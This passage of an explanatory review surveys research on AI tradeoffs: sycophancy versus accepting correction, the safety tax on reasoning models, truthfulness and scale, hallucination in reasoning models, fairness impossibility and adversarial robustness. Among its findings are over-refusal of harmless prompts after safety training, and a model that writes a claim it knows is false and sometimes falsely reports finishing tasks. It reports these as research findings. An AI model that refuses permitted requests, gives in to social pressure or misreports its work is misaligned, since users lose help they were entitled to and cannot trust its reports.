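A model can become more resistant in two ways, and only one of them directly threatens receptivity. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how strongly a model prefers the true answer to a false one:

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The model's truth margin is the value of S before any pressure. Pressure towards the false answer lowers S, and the model gives that answer when S falls by more than the margin.

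Suppose a model favours a right answer by a margin of 2, and a challenger who is wrong shifts it towards another answer by 3. The model gives in. Training could prevent this by raising the margin to 4 or by halving the shift to 1.5. Now suppose the same model favours a wrong answer by 2, and a challenger who is right shifts it by 3. Halving the shift would make the model reject this correction, but raising the margin on answers it already gets right would not, unless the training also raised the margin on its mistakes.

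De Marez and colleagues applied this to 56 open-weight models, using 13 kinds of social pressure. Claims from an expert were the most effective and overturned 55 per cent of correct answers. Among matched pairs, instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) reduced the share of overturned answers from 23.3 to 16.3 per cent. Nearly all of this benefit came from larger truth margins. Sensitivity to pressure did not clearly change when measured relative to the spread of each model's own margins.

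If that holds more widely, much of the resistance that models gain from ordinary post-training need not make them less open to correction. The study can't confirm this because the challengers were always wrong and the model always initially favoured the truth, so it doesn't show whether the same training made models more confident in their mistakes.

Hussain and Nielbo's results also suggest that knowledge of a subject affects conformity. When averaged over their models, conformity was much lower on MMLU subjects with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.92. The number of active parameters did not predict how often a model conformed.

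### Training for both

The clearest tests change a model's training and measure how often it resists pressure and how often it accepts correction. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had two small models argue about trivia questions, generating several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by counting the right answers in it and in the replies that followed, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models learned only from examples of resisting a wrong answer, and others from an equal mix of resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones.

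The test used dialogues written in advance, half challenging a right answer and half correcting a wrong one. Every model therefore faced the same questions, which avoids the problem in the comparisons above. The table gives resistance, then receptivity, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | No extra training | Resistance only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25%, 66% | 65%, 22% | 53%, 59% |
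| Llama 3.1 8B | 27%, 59% | 55%, 19% | 62%, 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55%, 62% | 51%, 14% | 80%, 69% |

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that training for resistance alone greatly reduced receptivity in all three models. Balanced training raised both rates in the largest model, by 26 and 7 points. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it more than doubled resistance and hardly changed receptivity. Mistral's receptivity fell somewhat, but far less than when it was trained for resistance alone.

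They also examined how the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama decided when to switch. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative alone predicted its decision about 96 per cent of the time. The other speaker's apparent confidence did not significantly improve the prediction. So the model used knowledge it already had to judge which answer was more plausible, without new outside evidence. This is the best reason to think a snap answer might be selective, although the finding applies to trained models and Hussain and Nielbo tested only prompts.

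Tan and colleagues extended the approach to safety questions. They rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for rejecting misleading arguments and for accepting valid ones. On these questions, resistance rose from 6 to 86 per cent, while receptivity fell only from 72 to 70 per cent. Training for resistance alone reduced receptivity to 1 per cent.

Part of this gain may come from better safety knowledge, since the share of questions the model got right before any persuasion rose from 72 to 89 per cent. This rise also left only about 50 questions on which to measure the trained model's receptivity. The results for general knowledge were less impressive, as resistance rose from 3 to 26 per cent but receptivity fell from 99 to 89 per cent.

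Training a model both to resist pressure and to correct itself when given evidence doesn't always work. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on four datasets. The pressure came from users who merely insisted on a wrong answer, and the evidence came from reference notes that supported the right one. In one case, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure made it give in 33 points less often, but it also used evidence to correct itself about 50 points less often. Training for both goals improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. This combined training did worst with Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in to pressure to begin with.

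Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components were active when models gave in to pressure and when they responded to evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested the connection directly by deleting 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small models. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the team selected weights that supported following reliable sources, about a third were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so the two behaviours share some weights but not all.

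*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) measures both rates on the same questions. The model has to infer which of two possibilities is true from signals of known reliability, so the correct probability can be calculated. A user then disagrees with the model. The same disagreement counts as evidence if the prompt describes the user as reliable, and as mere pressure if it describes the user as no better than chance.

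Without any intervention, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted pressure 28 per cent of the time and updated correctly on evidence 88 per cent of the time. After training only for resistance, it resisted every challenge, including ones with new wording, but updated correctly only 1 per cent of the time because it had learned not to change its answer.

Yang and Yeung's alternative needs no training. They run the model once on a version of the prompt without the pressure, record the internal activity that carries its answer, and copy that activity into a second run on the original prompt. Both rates reached 100 per cent in 300 trials. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with the same approach, three models resisted all pressure and followed reliable corrections more often than before.

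This shows that one network can both resist pressure and accept correction, but the method leaves the hardest part of the problem to whoever writes the version of the prompt without pressure. That person must decide beforehand which parts are pressure and which are evidence. Yang and Yeung also trained a small add-on that works in a single run and needs no rewritten prompt. In 50 trials, it resisted pressure 73 per cent of the time and updated correctly 97 per cent of the time. It was less reliable than the full method but better than the original model on both measures.

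## Which earlier tradeoff claims survived later models?

Most claims about resistance and receptivity are too recent to have been tested on later models, but older tradeoff claims have been. Researchers have reported that training for good behaviour makes a model less capable, that larger models are less truthful and that reasoning models invent more facts. None of these claims has survived in its general form, although each described a real pattern in the models that first showed it.

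### Does training for good behaviour cost ability?

People call this supposed cost the alignment tax. Bai and colleagues tested for it in 2022 by comparing models of seven sizes before and after training them to be helpful and harmless, using seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

Training on human feedback made the small models worse. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and performed about as well as before when it contained a few. Models that had first trained on code also became better at programming. A laboratory that could afford only the small models would have seen performance fall in every model it tested, and Bai and colleagues warn against extrapolating from small models to large ones. Their result comes from a single model family, though, and the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter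 models, so the training examples may have suited the largest models best.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that learning from human feedback had almost no effect on a larger model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4 scored 73.7 per cent before this training and 74.0 per cent afterwards. Scores on individual exams changed much more, rising from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent on the quantitative part of an American graduate admissions test and falling from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent on a school-leavers' mathematics test. Some of this variation is probably chance, but an average change near zero can hide real losses in particular subjects.

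### The safety tax on reasoning models

The claim reappeared in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and trained it further for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which follows every question with a fixed short thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which includes long reasoning before the safe answer.

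| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this test, but left it worse at reasoning than Qwen was before reasoning training.

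Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable, but only for developers who train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Six months later, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) dropped that condition and defined the safety tax as a process in which safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance.

The original results already gave reasons for doubt. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models, both built on the same Qwen model. After SafeChain training, one of them, LIMO32B, fell from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent on a graduate-level science test, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Since LIMO32B did not become safer, something else about the training must have reduced its accuracy. The other model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only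 one point of accuracy and became somewhat safer. SafeChain's examples also came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less accuracy when the training text resembles its own writing.

They also observed that the better reasoners among the three models gave more harmful answers. If the two traits were unrelated, three models would rank in the same order on both one time in six.

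In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang (who led the original study) and colleagues followed up the suspicion about training text. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the result. Its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent with the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7 per cent with the rewritten ones. Its average safety score rose from 38.3 per cent to 99.5 per cent with the originals and to 96.3 per cent with the rewritten examples.

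Most of the tax in this case therefore came from the form of the examples rather than the lesson they taught. It is less clear which feature of the form was responsible. Rewriting brings the text closer to the model's own style, as Xie and colleagues intended, but it may also break up the fixed short thought, which could have been teaching the model not to think for long. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so much of the training on 1,000 may have been unnecessary.

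Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how the training could alter the network. Ordinary training can adjust every number in a weight matrix W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α sets its size. At rank 1, training changes a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix by adjusting 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Ordinary safety training had changed most layers of one model along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argued that refusing needs far fewer directions, and that the rest of the change was disrupting the model's reasoning.

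LoRA with rank 1 was enough to make the answers of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as ordinary training did. It also kept reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses on some tests and gains on others. The method worked less well on a model trained to follow instructions instead of to reason, so it is not a general solution. The evaluation measured only safety and reasoning, so a model that had begun refusing every sensitive request would have passed.

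That omission matters in the most recent of these attempts too. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they computed the direction in which to adjust the weights for safety, g_s, and the direction for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the safety step:

corrected g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r

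For example, if the safety step is (3, −1) and the reasoning step is (0, 1), the correction changes the safety step to (3, 0), which to a first approximation has no effect on reasoning. The effects of many steps can still add up to a small loss in reasoning.

In a 14-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3, and the average general ability score rose from 73.4 to 73.8. The gain in general ability is too small to be meaningful, because one more correct answer on the 30-question mathematics competition included in that average would raise it by more. General ability fell by 0.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. In DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the score on a test of broad knowledge fell by 1.3 points.

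The loss in reasoning had almost disappeared, but some of the gain in safety came with more refusals of harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 5 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones before the training and 48 per cent afterwards. The model in the main results appears to be this version, because the safety scores match exactly. Additional training on harmless prompts reduced the refusal rate to 22 per cent, still more than four times the starting rate.

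There is also some evidence of the reverse tradeoff, in which reasoning makes a model less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes. The largest increase was from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent, in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the smallest was from 18.3 to 20.0 per cent, in the 8-billion-parameter model. These models are small, but each comparison uses the same weights, so differences in weights can't explain the increases.

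Later work has narrowed the alignment tax to certain conditions. The tax is large when a developer trains a finished reasoning model on a separate batch of refusals, written in text unlike the model's own, and updates every weight. Even then, the worst figures probably overstate what competent developers face, because researchers proposing a remedy have a reason to choose a baseline with a large tax. The tax is small or absent under several other recipes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which added synthetic text about AI during pre-training, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

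### Are larger models less truthful?

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

They tested 14 models from four families. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J, an open variant of GPT-3, were all trained to imitate text, mostly from the web. UnifiedQA had a different architecture and further training on question answering. The table compares human judgments of the smallest and largest model in each family.

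| Family | Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | 37% to 20% | 73% to 98% | 14% to 18% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million to 6 billion | 44% to 27% | 54% to 90% | 10% to 18% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million to 1.5 billion | 35% to 29% | 69% to 90% | 12% to 21% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million to 2.8 billion | 58% to 54% | 49% to 65% | 8% to 19% |

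Lin and colleagues found that the largest model in every family was less truthful than the smallest, a result that became famous. But they counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as fully truthful. In every family, the largest model gave more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did.

For GPT-3, the fall of about 17 points in true answers came entirely from answers that were true but uninformative, which fell from 23 to 2 per cent of the total. About 19 per cent of informative answers were true for both the smallest and largest models, so the largest model gave more false answers mainly because it gave informative answers far more often.

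That explanation is incomplete, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot decline to answer. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 12 per cent lower than the smallest model in its family. Lin and colleagues argued that larger networks are better at imitating their training text, including its popular errors. To test this, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on these altered questions.

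The choice of questions exaggerated the trend for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tested a first batch on the 175-billion-parameter model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. On the 380 questions written without this filter, the 175-billion-parameter model was more truthful than the 6.7-billion-parameter version, though still less truthful than the smallest. GPT-Neo/J also became less truthful with size even though nobody had filtered questions against it, so the filter did not create the whole pattern.

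Lin and colleagues expected the decline from models that learn only by imitation, and did not present it as a law of scale. They suggested that training with other objectives would improve truthfulness more than making models larger. A prompt telling the largest GPT-3 model to be careful about the truth raised its share of true answers from 20 to 58 per cent. Most of that gain came from declining to answer, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 per cent.

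New models soon broke the trend. In an update to the paper, Lin and colleagues report that truthfulness on the multiple-choice version rose again at the largest sizes in three newer families. Anthropic's results are the most informative because they allow a comparison within one family. Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if their prompt always asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The largest models improved with size when they had this training, but showed the same decline as GPT-3 when they did not. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human preferences, also improved with size, as did DeepMind's Gopher, whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. Both the training objective and the training data could therefore change the direction of the trend.

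The update also shows how little can be predicted from a few models. A straight line fitted to InstructGPT's results predicted that a model with 10^20 parameters would score only 48 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for people. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress and noted that each model family supplied only three data points.

Bai and colleagues found that learning from human feedback improved TruthfulQA scores in their large models, and that the improvement grew with model size. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 per cent across the models tested, mostly in the first stage of post-training, when they learned from example answers. Training for human approval improves truthfulness only if the examples and judgements favour truthful answers.

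The 2021 finding still holds for models that imitate web text, on questions where that text is often wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, accordingly classifies it as unwanted imitation. Within about a year, the finding no longer held as a general claim about larger models.

### Do reasoning models invent more facts?

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Their system card compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, assuming that a model declined every question it got neither right nor wrong.

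| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | +31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | +26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

The rate of invented answers doubled from o1 to o3 and tripled from o1 to o4-mini. All three are reasoning models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, although many commentators concluded that better reasoning makes a model invent more answers. Isolating that effect would require comparing the same model with and without reasoning.

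The increase also has different causes in the two newer models. The share of questions that o3 answered was 29 percentage points higher than o1's, with correct answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, which produces more correct claims and more false ones. o4-mini is a smaller model that knows less about the world, and it got fewer questions right than o1 while attempting more of them.

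A later comparison by OpenAI separates knowledge from willingness to answer more clearly. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model of the next generation, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined 52 per cent, so a ranking by accuracy alone would favour o4-mini.

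The newer model mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. It was right on 46 per cent of the questions it attempted, compared with about 24 per cent if it had declined at random. In the threshold model of refusal, its threshold for answering had gone up, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Its accuracy fell by 2 points, while the share of all questions it answered wrongly fell by 49 points.

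Developers can train for this. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method whose reward distinguishes between correct answers, invented answers and admissions of uncertainty. It had the highest overall accuracy and the fewest invented answers of the methods compared. On questions that almost no method could answer correctly, it rarely invented answers, while the other methods often did.

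Models can also become more willing to answer from one release to the next. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions in 41 subjects that models must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, and above all other Claude models.

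A score of 0.57 means that the model got at most 21.5 per cent of the questions wrong, and exactly that many if it never declined to answer. Because the score barely moved, the additional right and wrong answers must have nearly cancelled. We would expect this if a model with much the same knowledge started answering questions it had about an even chance of getting right. Under this scoring rule, a model that is right with probability p gains 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above one half, whereas under a rule that counts only correct answers it should always guess.

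Mythos 5.1 "invents more" by some measures and less by others. It gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, however, it was much less likely than earlier models to misreport the contents of files or messages, and less likely to falsely claim that it had finished a task. It did worse than other recent Claude models on a test of honesty under pressure, but not because it lacked knowledge. When instructed to write that the moon landing was faked, it often complied because it considered the request low in harm, even though its reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false.

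The measured rise from o1 to o3 and o4-mini stands. The general rule that people drew from it, that better reasoning models must invent more, does not, since the next small reasoning model gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini. (Whether any model can avoid inventing facts altogether is a separate, mathematical question.)

### What changed between the first result and the later ones?

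| Claim | Models behind it | What later work changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and safety tax | Small models in one family; three reasoning models built on one Qwen model | Scale, training text, how much of the network could change | Narrowed |
| Larger models are less truthful | 14 models, mostly trained only to imitate text | Objective and data; the measure also affects the size of the trend | Narrowed |
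| Reasoning models invent more | Two new models and one older one | Willingness to decline, and the measure | Refuted as a general rule |

Scale removed the tax in Bai and colleagues' models but created the decline in the GPT-3 models. Waiting for bigger models is therefore a poor test of a tradeoff unless the training recipe also changes.

The choice of measure mattered in all three cases. Counting "No comment" as a true answer made small models look better than they were, and counting only correct answers did the same for o4-mini. Leaving out over-refusal made the downsides of some remedies for the safety tax look smaller than they were.

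These three cases are not enough to estimate how often such claims fail. They are well known partly because later models overturned them, and tradeoffs that persist attract fewer follow-up papers. Claude's relative strength in software engineering, for instance, lasted through most generations. Even if the three cases were a random sample, three failures out of three would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 29 per cent.

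## What would prove that a tradeoff is fundamental?

Only a proof that covers every possible recipe can establish that a tradeoff is fundamental, and such a proof holds only under its assumptions. Researchers have proved that several pairs of desirable properties conflict, but these proofs vary widely in how well their assumptions fit real systems and in how large a loss they imply.

### A conflict that follows from arithmetic

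In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk-prediction tool used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both observations were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that they were bound to occur together.

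A hypothetical tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. The base rate, or share of people who reoffend, is 50 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other. In both groups, the tool has a precision of 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, and a detection rate of 0.8, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of those who reoffend. We can calculate each group's false positive rate from these figures.

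| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In general, if p is the base rate,

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × detection rate

The formula doesn't depend on how the tool works, so it applies to a neural network, a short list of rules and a human judge. The conflict disappears in two cases. If the base rates are equal, the false positive rates are too. If precision is 1, the tool flags nobody by mistake in either group, even if it misses some people who reoffend.

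Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They require calibration within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. They also require the two groups to have the same average score among people who reoffend (y) and the same average among people who don't (x). Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, which for the two groups above gives

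0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5
0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions, such as giving everyone the same score. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are therefore the only exceptions here. A precision of 1 is no longer enough, because calibration also applies to people who were not flagged. With a detection rate of 0.8, about 17 per cent of those people would reoffend in one group and 5 per cent in the other, so a low score would mean a different risk in each group.

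The proofs show that a gap must exist, but its size depends on the tool. If the invented tool had a precision of 0.95, its false positive rates would be 4.2 and 1.1 per cent. One would still be four times the other, but they would differ by 3 percentage points instead of 15.

In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal detection rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high. A developer can choose which kind of equality to give up, and some choices are much worse than others. Chouldechova calculates that keeping precision equal while equalising false positive rates would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend. Equalising both error rates instead would require a precision of about 0.70 for Black defendants, compared with 0.59 for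 white ones. (The base rates themselves are uncertain, because the data miss crimes that the police never solve.)

### Eighteen image classifiers

Tiny changes to a photograph, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier misidentify it. A classifier that resists such changes is adversarially robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measured robustness by the smallest change that made a model fail, and concluded that there was a clear tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

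Their main evidence was a curve fitted to six of the 18 models:

smallest change = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate)

They chose these six because the six made up the observed frontier, which slopes downwards by definition. The full set of 18 models also came from only seven architecture families, and models in the same family were about equally robust. Within three of the families, deeper models were slightly more robust and generally more accurate. All 18 were designed for accuracy, so the sample could not show what training for robustness would achieve.

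The curve also fails when extended to later models. It reaches zero at an error rate of about 12 per cent, so the change needed to fool a model with more than 88 per cent accuracy would have a negative size, which is impossible. The best ImageNet accuracy reached 91 per cent in 2022. That year, *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* cited the 18 models as evidence for a general principle that accuracy and robustness conflict.

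### A case where robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong feature, which matches the class 95 per cent of the time, and many weak features, which each carry very little information.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. A classifier that averages them all is right 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. The classifier is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, although the strong feature has hardly changed.

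No other classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this task. When the attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Those ordinary examples make up 5 per cent of the data. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it can get at most a fifth of the matching attacked examples right. These make up 95 per cent of all attacked examples, which limits accuracy under attack to 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. (Getting the remaining attacked examples right would use up the same allowance of errors less efficiently.)

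If p is the chance that the strong feature is right, the general limit is

accuracy under attack ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

A classifier with 96 per cent ordinary accuracy can therefore reach at most 76 per cent under attack. One that uses only the strong feature scores 95 per cent with or without an attack. Lowering ordinary accuracy from 99 to 95 per cent raises the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points.

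This result holds for every classifier, even one trained on unlimited data, but it requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attacker who can shift each weak feature by at least twice its average. It also depends on what counts as an adversarial example. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses a narrower definition that excludes the reversed examples.

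Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found that the conflict can disappear even in similar bell-curve data. If the amount an attacker can change the data in each direction is proportional to how much the data varies in that direction, the same classifier is best at every attack strength.

### Do real images meet the condition?

In the constructed task, examples of the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real images. In each of four standard datasets, they measured the distance, defined as the largest difference in any pixel, between the two closest training images from different classes. They left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

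| Dataset | Usual attack size | Closest images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In each dataset, the distance between classes is at least three times the attack size. If the distance is more than twice the attack size, an attacked image is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right, with or without the attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff results from current training methods and is not inherent.

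That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The proof concerns every image that could belong to a class, whereas Yang and colleagues measured distances in finite samples, where close pairs may be missing, as they acknowledge. Their classifier also depends on the full extent of each class, which no training method can learn exactly from a sample. They make a good case that the constructed task is a poor model of these datasets, but they do not show how to train a network that is both accurate and robust.

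Their own networks were far from this ideal. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent accuracy and zero under attack, while their most robust network scored 84.7 and 52.3 per cent. Still, adding dropout to one robust training method improved both scores. Dropout is a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Ordinary accuracy rose from 85.6 to 86.4 per cent, and accuracy under attack from 46.6 to 49.0.

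More recently, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found the same mixture of persistent losses and gradual improvement when it compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the dataset and attack. A few matched their baselines or beat them by at most 0.4 points, but those baselines either had a related architecture or were trained with an older recipe.

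The loss in accuracy has shrunk. On ImageNet, the average accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.6 per cent in 2019 to 77.4 per cent in 2024, the latest year in Bunzel's data. The best ordinary model improved only from 87.5 to 91.0 per cent over the same period.

Whether accuracy and robustness appear to conflict depends on which models researchers compare. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training one model against stronger attacks cut its ordinary accuracy from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent and raised its robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. A different training method did slightly better than the original on both measures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists 17 robust ImageNet models. Among the 11 least robust, ordinary and robust accuracy have a correlation of about +0.55. With so few models,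 this could be chance, but it doesn't suggest a strong conflict.

There is good evidence that particular training recipes trade accuracy for robustness, and no known recipe achieves both robustness and the best ordinary accuracy. But nobody has proved that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable for real images at the usual attack sizes.

### Must a language model invent facts?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated language model invents facts. In its idealised setting, the training text is a random sample of documents that each contain at most one fact, and every fact is true. The facts are arbitrary, like what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, so the model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. The model writes its documents without a prompt.

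The bound applies to models that are calibrated in a special sense. For any probability z, the statements that a model produces with probability z must each make up, on average, a share z of real text. Calibration usually means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The proof uses a standard statistical estimate. If 20 per cent of the facts in the training sample appear exactly once, then about 20 per cent of the facts in new text will be missing from the sample. The facts the model has seen make up only the other 80 per cent, so about 20 per cent of a calibrated model's output must be statements it has never seen. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, so nearly all of that 20 per cent is false.

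With n training documents, the simplest version of the bound is

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability if unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for every fact and 20 per cent of facts seen once, a perfectly calibrated model invents facts at least 19.3 per cent of the time. With these numbers, the bound guarantees nothing if miscalibration is 0.2 or more.

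Kalai and Vempala stress that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. It gives no reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training text, or to get arithmetic wrong. The result also depends on assumptions about unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of them, the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

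*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". A model that always says this never invents anything, but it fails at the goal of pre-training, which is to match the distribution of the training text.

The conflict is therefore between matching how often statements occur in real text and rarely stating falsehoods about arbitrary facts that seldom or never appear in the training text. Neither proof shows that truthfulness conflicts with general ability. Post-training can give up the match with real text to reduce these falsehoods, and most users would hardly miss it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training largely because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

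A model that abstains answers fewer questions, but the loss can be small. GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, and its accuracy was only 2 points lower. A more general conflict remains in theory. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

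### How large is the forced loss?

A limit can be real and still be far from what existing models achieve. To find out how far, researchers have to calculate the smallest loss possible for any model and compare it with the losses of actual models.

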